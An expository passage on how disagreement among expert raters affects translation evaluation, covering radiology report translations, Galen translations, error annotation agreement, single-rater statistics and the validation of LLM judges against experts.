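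In specialised texts, experts often have to weigh professional convention against plain wording. Yamagishi and colleagues note that Japanese radiology reports follow fixed patterns of wording and sentence style, so radiologists may dislike a translation that is correct but unconventional.

Literary translators face a similar choice between staying close to the source culture and adapting to the reader's. Wang and Di (2026), in *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, had people rate Japanese translations of 500 passages from the classic Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Chinese raters favored faithfulness to the source culture, while Japanese raters favored translations that fitted Japanese culture. Professors also scored more strictly than students. In their published Japanese translations of the novel, Inami Ryoichi put accessibility first, while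 Ito Sohei stayed closer to the Chinese.

Experts can decide how much each criterion counts before they start rating. For *SwiLTra-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for Swiss legal translation, legal experts agreed on a system of point deductions, discussed borderline cases and gave less emphasis to readability than to completeness and accuracy. This makes the scores more comparable, but the ranking is a good guide only for readers who share those priorities.

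### Preference for one system

A rater-specific preference looks like this:

| | System X | System Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 84 | 78 | X ahead by 6 |
| Expert 2 | 78 | 84 | Y ahead by 6 |
| Expert 3 | 81 | 81 | None |

Suppose Expert 1 prefers translation X and scores it higher on both accuracy and fluency, while Expert 2 prefers translation Y and scores it higher on both. Their disagreement cannot then come from weighting the two criteria differently. They may be responding to something the criteria leave out, such as sentence length.

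Researchers can look at individual passages to tell whether an expert prefers one system's style or weighs criteria such as accuracy differently from other experts. An expert who cares most about accuracy will favor whichever system is more accurate on a given passage, while one who prefers a system's style will favor that system even on passages where the other is more accurate.

Some preferences depend more on who a reader thinks translated the text than on the text itself. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin et al., 2026), 15 avid readers compared professional and LLM translations of 15 recent novels, with two readers per book. They identified the machine translation in only 17 of 30 attempts, but they tended to prefer the version they believed was human. Two readers who guessed differently could therefore lean in opposite directions on the same book. When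 they compared short sections side by side, however, the readers as a group preferred the human translation, choosing it 522 times out of 772.

### The two radiologists

When the radiologists chose the version that read more like a radiologist's own report, Radiologist 1 picked DeepSeek's translation 64% of the time and Radiologist 2 picked the human-edited one 66% of the time. Yamagishi and colleagues think differences in structure probably explain the radiologists' different impressions of style. DeepSeek's translations were shorter, with a median of 481.5 characters compared with 517.5 for the human-edited ones, and their sentences averaged 24.7 characters compared with 27.3.

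A preference for short reports might explain why Radiologist 1 leaned towards DeepSeek, but it can't explain most of the individual choices. The published test statistic implies that DeepSeek's version was shorter in roughly three-quarters of the reports or more. If Radiologist 1 had simply favored the shorter text, DeepSeek would have won on overall quality in far more than 51% of the reports. Yamagishi and colleagues could test this by checking whether Radiologist 1 chose DeepSeek's version more often when it was much shorter.

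Weighting may also have played a part. This table shows how many more times each radiologist preferred DeepSeek's version than the human-edited one:

| | Terminology | Readability | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | +9 | +39 | +34 |
| Radiologist 2 | −32 | +6 | −28 |

Radiologist 1's overall result is close to their readability result, and Radiologist 2's is close to their terminology result, so they may have prioritized different criteria. But different weighting can't be the only reason they differed, because their QWK was close to zero for both readability and terminology.

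### Where an error begins, its type and its seriousness

When experts mark errors, researchers can see more precisely what the experts disagree about. *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation* (Lommel, Popović and Burchardt, 2014) reported on professional translators who marked 150 sentences in each of four language pairs. Kappa between two translators ranged from 0.18 to 0.36.

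One Spanish translation described a first-year student as "primer año estudiante de PPE" (PPE is a university degree). The translators agreed that the word order was wrong but disagreed about whether the error included "de PPE". Spanish allows two orders, and "de PPE" has to move in only one of them.

The same sentence used "es" ("is") where the English had "you're". Only one of the three translators marked this, classifying it as an agreement error. Lommel and colleagues point out that it could also be classified as a mistranslation or an omitted "you", depending on which correct Spanish sentence the translator has in mind.

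Translators also disagreed about whether a sentence contained any errors. In 8% to 15% of sentences, depending on the language pair, one translator found no error and another found at least one.

Recent results are similar. Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026), in *LQM*, had linguists and trained native speakers mark translations between English and Arabic dialects, with two people marking each of 377 items. The F1 scores show how far their marks matched:

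| What had to match | F1 |
|---|---|
| Some overlap in the marked text | 0.82 |
| The exact start and end | 0.44 |
| Broad type, where marks overlapped | 0.66 |
| Seriousness, where marks overlapped | 0.63 |
| Detailed type, where marks overlapped | 0.48 |
| Marked text, type and seriousness together | 0.39 |

Not all of these disagreements affect a comparison between systems. An MQM score doesn't depend on where an error begins and depends very little on the error's type, but it depends much more on how serious the error is. In Magdy and colleagues' scoring, a critical error counts 25 times as much as a minor one.

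Kunilovskaya's two teachers agreed on the seriousness of only about 34% of the errors they had both found. After their discussion, this rose to 60%. Agreement on whether an error concerned meaning or language stayed at about 80%.

Experts agree less about style than about meaning. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, F1 between rounds of human marking was 0.37 for mistranslations and 0.36 for omissions, but only 0.19 for awkward phrasing, the second most common type of error.

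### Consensus in the Galen study

Experts can also discuss their differences until they agree. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, did this for 60 English translations of Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. Three LLMs each translated 20 passages, half from a treatise on the qualities of the body that already had two published English translations and half from a manual of drug recipes that had none.

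Several of Galen's terms have more than one correct translation. *Energeia* can be "activity" or "function", and *pepsis* can be "concoction" or "digestion". Scholars still disagree about the exact meaning of other terms, such as *chalkanthos*, a copper compound. Two experts could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a translation contains an error and how serious it is.

Zainaldin and colleagues limited differences in weighting by scoring only terminology and content, not style. At least two experts marked every translation without knowing which LLM had produced it. The experts then met and settled every disagreement about the type and seriousness of errors.

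That consensus shows that specialists could accept every mark after discussing it, and it makes careless mistakes less likely. The largest differences are also hard to dispute. The experts found 57 critical errors in the drug recipes and 5 in the treatise, and many of the terms the LLMs got wrong have an unambiguous English equivalent.

But 100% is the result of the procedure and doesn't measure how well the experts agreed. They would have ended at 100% whether they had first matched on 90% of errors or 30%. Zainaldin and colleagues don't report agreement before the meetings.

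Consensus also can't show whether an expert was persuaded or just gave way. Manuela Marai, a co-author who marked the translations with Zainaldin's help, had also translated the drug recipes for the study. The agreed standard may therefore reflect one scholar's reading of the text.

Whether experts call an error major or critical can change a translation's result. Each translation starts at 100 and loses 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, with the deductions divided by its length in hundreds of words. A 300-word translation with one error scores 98.3 if the error is major and 91.7 if it is critical. Zainaldin and colleagues counted 95 or more as a high pass and 87 up to 95 as a low pass, and in a stricter version any critical error meant a fail. Nine of the 60 translations passed on their scores but failed the stricter version, only because the experts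 had called at least one error critical.

Zainaldin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores reflect one team's standards. Another team would be unlikely to overturn the difference between the two texts, but it might well reverse the order of the two best LLMs on the treatise, Gemini (97.1) and Claude (96.2), because their scores differ by only about three minor errors per passage.

### Rating the same translation twice

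Researchers can separate personal standards from noise by having each expert rate some items a second time without warning. An expert's two ratings of an item both reflect what all experts see in it and that expert's own stable standard, while ratings from two different experts share only what all experts see. The difference between how well experts agree with themselves and how well they agree with each other therefore estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from personal standards.

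Lommel and colleagues cite maximums of 0.65 for raters' agreement with themselves and 0.40 for agreement between raters in the WMT campaigns. If both figures came from the same set of ratings, roughly 40% of the variation would be shared among raters, 25% would come from raters' stable personal standards and 35% would be noise.

Kocmi and colleagues' ESA experiment, however, shows no sign of stable personal standards, because raters matched their own earlier scores less closely than different groups matched each other. Riley and colleagues found both noise and personal standards. Their translators marked errors they had missed the first time, but also kept more of their own marks than of a colleague's.

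When Riley and colleagues' translators revised their own marks without seeing anyone else's, the revised marks agreed slightly more with another translator's first marks, with F1 rising by about 0.02 in both language pairs. If the translators had differed only in their standards, a second look would not be expected to increase their agreement.

The same test would have helped with the radiologists. Based on how often each radiologist chose each overall-quality rating, Radiologist 1 would repeat a choice by chance 39% of the time and Radiologist 2 36%. With 50 hidden repeats, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, so a radiologist who repeated 80% of their choices would clearly have firm standards of their own, while one who repeated 40% would be close to guessing.

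Having an expert rate the same translations twice is an imperfect test of consistency, because the expert may remember the first answers if the gap is short, or change standards if it is long. A consistent expert can still be wrong, since someone who misunderstands a term will mark it wrongly every time.

### Whether to remove disagreement

Researchers disagree about what to do with the differences that remain between careful experts. Some treat them as error and try to remove them with training, rules or better rating methods. Their best argument is that differences people attribute to taste often shrink when the rating method improves. Earlier researchers tended to blame inconsistent ratings of machine-written text on individual preferences, but *RankME* (2018) reported significantly more reliable and consistent ratings from a method that combined continuous scales with comparisons between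 texts.

A clear rule can also settle how heavily to weight an error. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* analysed WMT ratings of translations into Egyptian Arabic, about 60% of which were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Many of those in Modern Standard Arabic were accurate, so raters could have disagreed about how much to penalise them. But the instructions required a score of zero for the wrong variety, and Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.90 in every type of text. The zeros also raised alpha by spreading out the scores.

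Another approach is to choose raters who agree. *SSA-COMET* (2025), a study of translation involving African languages, selected two evaluators for each language pair who agreed with each other more than 80% of the time and were consistent in their own ratings. This removes careless raters, but also careful ones who apply a different standard.

In Kunilovskaya's study, a jury of six scored 70 student translations. Removing one juror raised alpha from 0.57 to 0.68. The scores alone can't show whether that juror was careless or had a different idea of a good translation.

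Other researchers treat disagreement as information. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that the usual effort to minimise disagreement assumes a single true answer and neglects cases where several are plausible. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* adds that disagreement can come from the rater, the item or the context, even in tasks that seem objective.

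The strongest argument for keeping disagreement is that forcing agreement can change what the ratings measure. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018) warn in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* that forced agreement could reward machine-written text that is less like natural human language. Raters agree most easily on what a rule can capture, so developers who aim for high scores may follow the rule at the expense of good writing. If Zainaldin and colleagues had required "digestion" for *pepsis*, raters would have agreed perfectly on that word but marked correct translations as wrong.

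Training is therefore a good response to missed errors and differences in severity. A rule about weighting makes sense when the readers' needs are known, as with a translation meant for Egyptians. It is much harder to justify when both renderings are correct or when experts prefer different styles. In 2014, Lommel and colleagues wrote clearer guidelines and a decision tree for their translators, but still expected some disagreement because it is inherent in judging translations.

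Researchers can also train their raters and still keep each person's original ratings. They can average the ratings or settle the differences later, but if they publish only the result, nobody else can recover the disagreement. Plank lists public datasets that keep the separate ratings.

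## What one expert's verdict can and cannot establish

Published ratings can show disagreement only if more than one expert rated the same translations. If only one expert rated them, the results can look precise and still depend on who that expert was.

### The chest CT study with one radiologist

If Yamagishi and colleagues had recruited only one of their two radiologists, they would probably have analysed the preferences with a sign test. This test leaves out ties and gives the probability that a rater with no real preference would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

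Radiologist 1 had a preference for overall quality in 120 reports and chose the LLM's version in 77 of them. Chance alone would give about 60, give or take five or six (two-sided p of about 0.003). Radiologist 2 had a preference in 92 reports and chose the human-edited version in 60 of them, against 46 expected by chance (p of about 0.005).

The same calculation works for terminology and readability. Yamagishi and colleagues themselves published the p-values for which version reads more like a radiologist's own report.

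| | Radiologist 1 alone | Radiologist 2 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | No clear difference (35 to 26 for the LLM, p = 0.31) | Human-edited better (53 to 21, p < 0.001) |
| Readability | LLM better (77 to 38, p < 0.001) | No clear difference (22 to 16 for the LLM, p = 0.42) |
| Overall quality | LLM better (77 to 43, p = 0.003) | Human-edited better (60 to 32, p = 0.005) |
| Reads like a radiologist's report | LLM, in 64% of choices (p = 0.002) | Human-edited, in 66% of choices (p = 0.002) |

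In Radiologist 1's ratings, the LLM matched the human-edited translations on terminology and beat them on everything else, while in Radiologist 2's ratings it matched them on readability and lost on everything else. A paper based on either radiologist alone would have had a blinded expert, 150 reports and a consistent set of findings.

The last row is inconsistent with the methods, which describe a one-sided test of whether a rater chose the human-edited version more than half the time. Radiologist 1 chose it only 36% of the time, so that test can't give 0.002. The published figure must come from a two-sided test or a test in the other direction. Both p-values would still be significant if doubled to 0.004.

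Yamagishi and colleagues warn that a study with a single human rater may reflect that person's preferences instead of a shared clinical standard.

### Why more reports don't help

A rater's net preference is the share of reports where they preferred the LLM's version minus the share where they preferred the human-edited one. For overall quality, Radiologist 1's net preference was +0.23 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.37) and Radiologist 2's was −0.19 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.06). Each interval excludes both zero and the other radiologist's result. The average of the two results is +0.02.

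With ten times as many reports and the same proportions, the intervals would narrow to [0.18, 0.27] and [−0.23, −0.15], still on opposite sides of zero.

The formula for the uncertainty of an average shows why. If n raters each rate the same m items, the variance of their average preference is:

variance = P ÷ n + (S + E ÷ n) ÷ m

- P is how much raters differ in their net preference between the systems, which is rater-specific preference.
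- S is how much items differ in ways that all raters respond to.
- E is everything else, including noise and tastes that affect only some items.

The second part of the variance shrinks as the number of items grows, but the first part depends only on the number of raters. For a single rater, the variance is P + (S + E) ÷ m, so it can never fall below P, no matter how many items that person rates.

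The radiologists' overall-quality ratings give estimates of 0.081 for P, 0.016 for S and 0.648 for E. The table uses these to show what happens when one radiologist rates more reports. The last column assumes that radiologists on average have no preference between the two systems, but that individual preferences vary and are normally distributed.

| Reports rated by one radiologist | Standard error from the reports | Standard error from the choice of rater | Total | Chance of a "significant" winner |
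|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.067 | 0.285 | 0.293 | 66% |
| 300 | 0.047 | 0.285 | 0.289 | 75% |
| 1,500 | 0.021 | 0.285 | 0.286 | 89% |

The usual significance test allows for the uncertainty in the second column but not the third. It should find a false winner 5% of the time, but here it would do so about two-thirds of the time with 150 reports. Adding reports would raise that rate, because the test gets better at detecting the individual radiologist's leaning, which is real but is weak evidence of how other radiologists lean.

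Adding a second radiologist helps much more. One radiologist rating 300 reports gives a standard error of 0.289, while two radiologists each rating the same 150 reports give 0.207 with the same total number of ratings.

These figures are rough because two raters are too few to estimate P well. The ratings would also fit leanings that typically vary by as little as 0.11, rather than the estimated 0.285. Even then, the choice of rater would matter more than the choice of 150 reports, and a single-rater study would find a false winner about a third of the time.

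Two radiologists are also too few to establish what radiologists in general prefer. A standard 95% interval for the average preference would extend 2.6 either side of +0.02, beyond both ends of the scale, which runs from −1 to +1.

### Which claim a single rater's result supports

Brain-imaging researchers have made a similar mistake. In their experiments, many people look at the same small set of pictures or words, and the usual analysis allows for differences between people but not between pictures or words. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) gives the example of a study that compares the brain's response to "chair", "house" and "tree" with its response to "run", "pay" and "speak". Researchers would want to conclude that a brain region responds more to nouns than to verbs, but the usual test only supports a claim about those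 six words.

Westfall and colleagues found that 63 of the 100 experiments they reviewed had this problem. They also note that the same mistake can push the false positive rate above 50% in other areas of psychology.

In a single-rater study of translations, a sign test on one radiologist's ratings can support the claim that this radiologist prefers the LLM's translations, but not that radiologists in general do.

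Radiology has a standard way of handling this, because researchers often compare two kinds of scan by having several radiologists read both. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, distinguish analyses that treat the readers as fixed, whose conclusions apply only to those readers, from analyses that treat them as a random sample of similar readers.

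A study needs far more patients if its conclusions are to apply to radiologists other than those who took part. Hillis and Schartz show this with data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the wall of the aorta on two kinds of MRI. They calculated how many patients a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference in accuracy, if the conclusions were to apply to other radiologists and other patients. It would need 170 patients with six radiologists and 213 with five. With three, even 2,000 wouldn't be enough.

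When researchers can't recruit enough readers to generalise, Hillis and Schartz recommend a fixed-reader analysis. They consider such a study a useful first step if it states clearly whom its conclusions apply to, which they say authors often fail to do. A single-rater translation study can be reported in the same way.

### How the assignment of raters affects rankings

Evaluations of machine translation usually compare many systems, and several raters divide the work. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied how this division affects whether a second evaluation would rank the systems the same way (*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*).

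Stable ranking probability is the share of pairs of studies in which the second study finds the same direction for every significant difference found in the first. If the first study finds system A significantly better than B and C significantly better than D, the second must also rank A above B and C above D, but its differences don't have to be significant. If the two radiologists' overall-quality ratings were treated as two separate studies, their stable ranking probability would be zero.

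Riley and colleagues collected MQM ratings from professional translators for 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems on 181 documents. Three translators rated every document. The researchers then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings.

Stability improved most when one rater scored every system's translation of the same document. In English–German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with no grouping. Without grouping, a lenient rater may happen to get more of one system's translations. *Experts, Errors, and Context* had recommended this method in 2021, and Song and colleagues adopted it in their comparison of rating methods. But grouping can't remove a rater's preference for one system.

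Riley and colleagues also found that with a fixed budget, rating each document once was better than rating half as many documents twice. A study that rates each document once can still use several raters, and Riley and colleagues recommend splitting the work equally among them.

By the formula for uncertainty, spreading the same number of ratings across more radiologists also reduces the standard error. If one radiologist rated all 150 pairs of CT reports, the standard error would be 0.293. If five radiologists rated 30 pairs each, it would be 0.144. But then no two radiologists would have rated the same report, so the researchers couldn't measure agreement.

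The results on sharing the work equally were mixed. In English–German, stability was higher when all raters did the same amount. In English–Chinese, it was higher when a few raters did most of the work. The likely reason is how closely the raters agreed about the systems overall. These figures convert the published rank correlations into the approximate share of system pairs that two raters put in the same order:

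| | On a single document | Over all the documents both rated |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 70% | 85% |
| English–Chinese | 65% | 93% |

The English–Chinese raters ranked the systems similarly, so one of them could have stood in for the others reasonably well. In English–German, two raters disagreed on the order of about 15% of the system pairs, or roughly 16 of 105. The researchers could see this difference only because several people had rated the same documents.

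Another common check is to rank the systems on random parts of the data and compare the result with the ranking on all of it, as Zouhar and colleagues did to measure stability. This shows whether there are enough translations, but not whether other raters would agree. For example, a random half of Radiologist 1's ratings would favor the LLM's version more than 99% of the time, and a random half of Radiologist 2's would favor the human-edited version just as reliably.

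Outside translation, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when researchers ignore the fact that the same people rate many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, they used data in which 123 people had rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations to simulate comparisons between a model that matched the human responses and one that was slightly worse. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.019 when they drew each conversation's raters separately and 0.045 when they kept the same raters across all the conversations. In a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

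Pandita and colleagues recommend more ratings per item, which seems to contradict Riley and colleagues, but many of the measures Pandita's group used compare how opinions vary among people, such as the share who find a comment toxic, and one rating can't capture that. When they measured simple accuracy on the toxic comments, the cheapest design that worked had one rating per comment. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also cites a result that large budgets can favor labelling more items over relabelling the same ones, under certain assumptions about binary comparisons.

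### A study with one rater per translation

In *TransEvalnia*, Sproat, Zhao and Jones (2025) tested an LLM-based system for evaluating translations. To check it, they sent 200 Japanese translations of English proverbs and news sentences to two companies, which had professional translators score them from 1 to 5. One company used five translators and the other two, but only one person at each company scored any given translation.

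| Translations by | Company 1 (five raters) | Company 2 (two raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.84 | 4.37 |
| GPT-4o | 3.68 | 4.32 |
| Human reference | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.17 | 3.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.30 | 2.70 |

Both companies ranked the five sources in the same order, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But the correlation between their scores for individual translations was only about 0.5, and Company 2 scored every source 0.4 to 0.6 of a point higher.

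The design gives good evidence that the large differences are real. Mistral scored about a point below the human translations at both companies, and translators at two separate companies are unlikely to have all been biased against it.

The evidence for Sonnet's first place is weaker. The 200 translations were selected at random, so each source had about 40. If individual scores typically vary by about one point, the difference between two sources' averages has a standard error of about 0.22. Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o was smaller than that at both companies, 0.16 at one and 0.05 at the other. The two results also aren't fully independent because both companies scored the same translations, and a selection that happened to favor Sonnet would have increased its lead at both. Sonnet came first again, by 0.25, when Company 2 scored another random selection of 200.

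An LLM's evaluations may also have influenced the scores, because the raters read its evaluation of each translation before scoring it. Sproat and colleagues argue that the consistent rankings make a strong influence unlikely.

If the study had used only one of the companies, each translation would have had one score, with no way to tell whether a low score reflected a poor translation or a harsh rater. The second company made it possible to check the ranking, even though neither company had two people score the same translation.

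### The case for one expert

The simplest argument for using one expert is that it saves time. At 14 minutes per translation, the median in Popov and colleagues' study, one expert would need about 70 hours to rate two translations of each of 150 reports, and a second expert would need another 70.

Some texts also have very few qualified raters. When Sproat and colleagues tested their system on English translations of haiku, the company they hired used a single translator, a native speaker of both languages who could judge the subtler aspects of poetry. One expert's judgment is much better than none for a text like Galen's drug recipes, because few people can check an English translation of them against the Greek.

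A third argument, common in advice to companies that build products on LLMs, is that one expert provides a single, consistent standard. *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), on Hamel Husain's site hamel.dev, recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator", perhaps a psychologist for a mental health chatbot. Other people can give feedback, but the expert has the final word on quality, which avoids conflicting labels and long debates. The advice allows for several raters at larger organisations or where a product serves different cultures.

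Ratings of translations partly support this argument. In Zouhar and colleagues' smaller experiment, a translator's two scores for the same translation differed by 5.9 points on average under the standard ESA guidelines, while two translators' scores differed by 15.9. One person's scores are therefore easier to compare with each other than scores from several people. But the repeated translations came from the same document, so memory may have made the scores more consistent, and Kocmi and colleagues' raters showed no such consistency after two months.

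Relying on one expert also hides disagreement without resolving it. Two radiologists reached opposite conclusions about translating chest CT reports into Japanese, even though the task is narrow. This weakens the guide's suggestion that a company may have made its product too broad if it feels it needs five experts to judge a single interaction.

The argument is strongest when the goal is to meet the expert's own standard. If the head of a radiology department decides how its reports should read, that person's preference for short sentences is part of the specification, and it is right to choose the system they prefer. P drops out of the formula because nobody is trying to generalise to other radiologists, and 150 reports would be plenty. But the company or department can't use the result as evidence that other radiologists would make the same choice, and it may have to repeat the evaluation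 when someone else takes over.

### Rules that ask for one reviewer

Some regulations require only one expert. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations in its July 2026 text, sets rules for health-care organisations that use machine translation. A qualified human translator must review the translation if:

- the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access to care,
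- accuracy is essential, or
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The rule doesn't require a second reviewer or a measure of agreement. A chest CT report would usually meet at least one of these conditions, since it is full of technical language.

According to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, the US Food and Drug Administration often recommends that several health professionals read the same cases in studies that validate new medical technology, because differences between readers can affect how well a technology appears to work.

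These two approaches are compatible because they serve different purposes. The translation rule is meant to catch errors in a particular document before a patient relies on it, while a validation study is meant to show how a tool will perform for people who weren't in the study. A hospital that has a translator check every document follows the rule, but it can't use those checks to show that one translation system is better than another.

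### Clear errors and close comparisons

One expert can be enough to show that a translation contains a clear error. An expert who notices that "sequela fibrotic changes" has become something like "prognostic symptom" can point to the words, and any other radiologist can confirm the mistake in a few seconds, so the claim doesn't depend on who made it. The advice to use a single domain expert also works this way in practice. *30th October 2024* (2024), an entry on Simon Willison's blog that summarises Husain's method, describes an expert who answers yes or no to whether the AI achieved the desired outcome and explains each answer in writing.

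It is much harder for one expert to show that there are no errors. Popov and colleagues' translators marked only 65% of the errors that a colleague rated as major. If an expert checks 150 reports and finds no serious mistranslations, the true rate is probably below 2%, assuming the expert catches every one. If the expert catches only 65%, the rate could be as high as 3%. Checking more reports lowers both figures, but it can't reveal a type of error that the expert never recognises, such as the mistranslation of a term the expert has always misunderstood.

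One expert can also be enough to compare systems or texts with very different numbers of serious errors. In the Galen study, an expert who overlooked half of the critical errors at random would still have found about 28 in the drug recipes and 2 or 3 in the treatise.

A comparison of two good translations depends on preferences that nobody can check against the source. The more raters differ, the larger one rater's lead must be to be convincing. Based on the estimates from the two radiologists, one radiologist's net preference over 150 reports would have to be beyond about 0.57 in either direction, for example favoring one translation in 75% of reports and the other in 18%, to be good evidence of what radiologists in general prefer. Radiologist 1's +0.23 and Radiologist 2's −0.19 are both far short of this.

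The 2025 ratings of GPT-4o mini's drafts and their revisions easily pass that test. On terminology, the net preference for the revisions was 0.91 among senior raters and 0.68 among junior raters.

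## Checking automatic judges against experts who disagree

An LLM judge is a large language model that rates output in place of a person. For 10,000 translations, Popov and colleagues put the cost at about $48,920 for one professional translator and between $20 and $1,720 for the LLM judges they tested. Researchers usually decide whether to trust a judge by how often it agrees with human raters. They learn little from that check when the human raters barely agree with each other, as happened with the two radiologists.

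### The three LLM judges in the chest CT study

Yamagishi and colleagues gave the 150 pairs of translations to three LLM judges. One was DeepSeek-V3.2, which had written one translation in each pair. The others were GPT-5, chosen as the high-end commercial model, and Mistral Large 3, chosen as more neutral. Each judge saw the English report and the two translations in random order, without being told where either translation came from. It compared them on the same four criteria the radiologists used and gave a short reason for each choice.

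All three judges strongly favored DeepSeek's translations:

| Share of reports where the rater preferred the LLM's version | Terminology | Readability | Overall quality | Reads like a radiologist's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 95% | 99% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 79% | 88% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 95% | 83% | 95% |
| Radiologist 1 | 23% | 51% | 51% | 64% (ties excluded) |
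| Radiologist 2 | 14% | 15% | 21% | 34% (ties excluded) |

The judges also rated far fewer pairs as ties. GPT-5 never rated a pair as equivalent in overall quality, while the radiologists did so 88 times in total.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was between −0.038 and 0.148 for an automatic judge and a radiologist, and between −0.010 and 0.286 for two automatic judges. QWK between the two judges was low even though they gave the same rating in 67% to 95% of reports, because almost all their ratings fell in one category.

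DeepSeek may have favored its own writing, but Mistral and GPT-5 also favored DeepSeek's, so self-preference can't be the whole explanation. Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that LLM judges favor text that sounds fluent and polished, and that they have too little knowledge of the conventions of Japanese radiology reports. The judges' written reasons fit this. When GPT-5 preferred DeepSeek's version for readability, the word "concise" appeared 87 times in its reasons, compared with twice when it preferred the human-edited version. But an LLM's stated reasons may not be what determined its choice.

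The judges also missed errors. GPT-5's reasons didn't mention DeepSeek's mistranslation of "sequela fibrotic changes", and the other two judges praised the terminology as accurate. None of the three flagged the wrong word order in the Japanese term for the right lobe of the thyroid. One judge rated the literal translation of "tree-in-bud appearance" favorably, and the other two didn't explicitly mark it down.

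### Whether the judges did worse than a second radiologist

Yamagishi and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are not enough for quality control in this field, and that an expert radiologist still needs to review the translations. They rest this partly on the judges' near-zero agreement with the radiologists. But the radiologists' agreement with each other was also near zero:

| QWK | Between the two radiologists | Between a judge and a radiologist (average of six pairs) | Between two judges (average of three pairs) |
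|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.197 |
| Readability | 0.059 | 0.078 | 0.091 |
| Overall quality | 0.021 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| Reads like a radiologist's report | 0.012 | 0.058 | 0.164 |

In 15 of the 24 comparisons between a judge and a radiologist, QWK was higher than between the two radiologists on the same criterion. The differences between the first two columns are all smaller than the standard error of the QWK between the radiologists, which is about 0.07. By this measure, a judge agreed with a radiologist about as well as the other radiologist did, so low agreement isn't evidence that the judges were worse.

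The judges agreed with the radiologists little more than a program that didn't read the reports would have. A program that always chose the LLM's version would match Radiologist 1 on 51.3% of the overall-quality ratings and Radiologist 2 on 21.3%, with a QWK of zero for both. DeepSeek matched them on 50.7% and 23.3%. Because it chose its own version for 142 of 150 reports, its QWK could not have exceeded about 0.19 with Radiologist 1 or 0.09 with Radiologist 2, even if its other eight choices had all matched theirs.

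The judges' lopsided preference for the LLM's version is much better evidence against them than their disagreement with the radiologists. Noise in the radiologists' ratings lowers their agreement with a judge, but it doesn't affect how often the judge chooses the LLM's version. For overall quality, the judges' net preference for the LLM's version ranged from +0.67 for GPT-5 to +0.89 for DeepSeek, while the two radiologists' were +0.23 and −0.19. If radiologists in general had no preference, about 95% of them would fall within 0.57 of zero, by a rough estimate from these two, and all three judges are outside that range.

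The judges chose DeepSeek's version even where it contained a mistranslation that any radiologist could confirm. This is evidence against the possibility that their lopsided preference was correct because DeepSeek's version was better in nearly every report.

In five reports, both radiologists preferred the human-edited terminology and all three judges preferred DeepSeek's. The content of these reports is stronger evidence than their number. Even if the radiologists chose independently, both would prefer the human-edited terminology in about nine reports, and judges who nearly always choose DeepSeek's version would disagree with them in most of those. Yamagishi and colleagues also took their examples only from reports where the radiologists agreed with each other and disagreed with the judges, so they could find errors that the judges missed but not errors that the judges caught and the radiologists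 overlooked.

Their conclusion is sound for the three judges and single prompt they tested. They advise using LLM judges for a first screening and having experts review anything meant for high-stakes use. Even for screening, a judge that praises a mistranslated finding should be checked for how many errors it lets through.

### The ceiling that unreliable ratings impose

Noisy human ratings limit how well any judge can agree with them, including a perfect one. The British psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect, called attenuation, in 1904:

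observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the expert)

The true correlation is the one that two sets of ratings would have if neither contained any noise. If a judge were perfect, with a reliability of 1 and a true correlation of 1 with the real differences in quality, its observed correlation with an expert would be the square root of the expert's reliability.

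Suppose each expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.25. A perfect automatic judge's ratings would correlate with each expert's at √0.25 = 0.50, while two experts' ratings would correlate with each other at only √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.25. The judge would agree with each expert better than the experts agree with each other, but a researcher who required a correlation of 0.7 would reject it.

Averaging several experts' ratings raises the highest agreement an automatic judge can reach with them, because some of the noise cancels out. The reliability of an average of n experts is n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), where r is the reliability of one expert.

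| Reliability of one expert | Correlation between two experts | Highest correlation for a perfect judge with one expert | With the average of five experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

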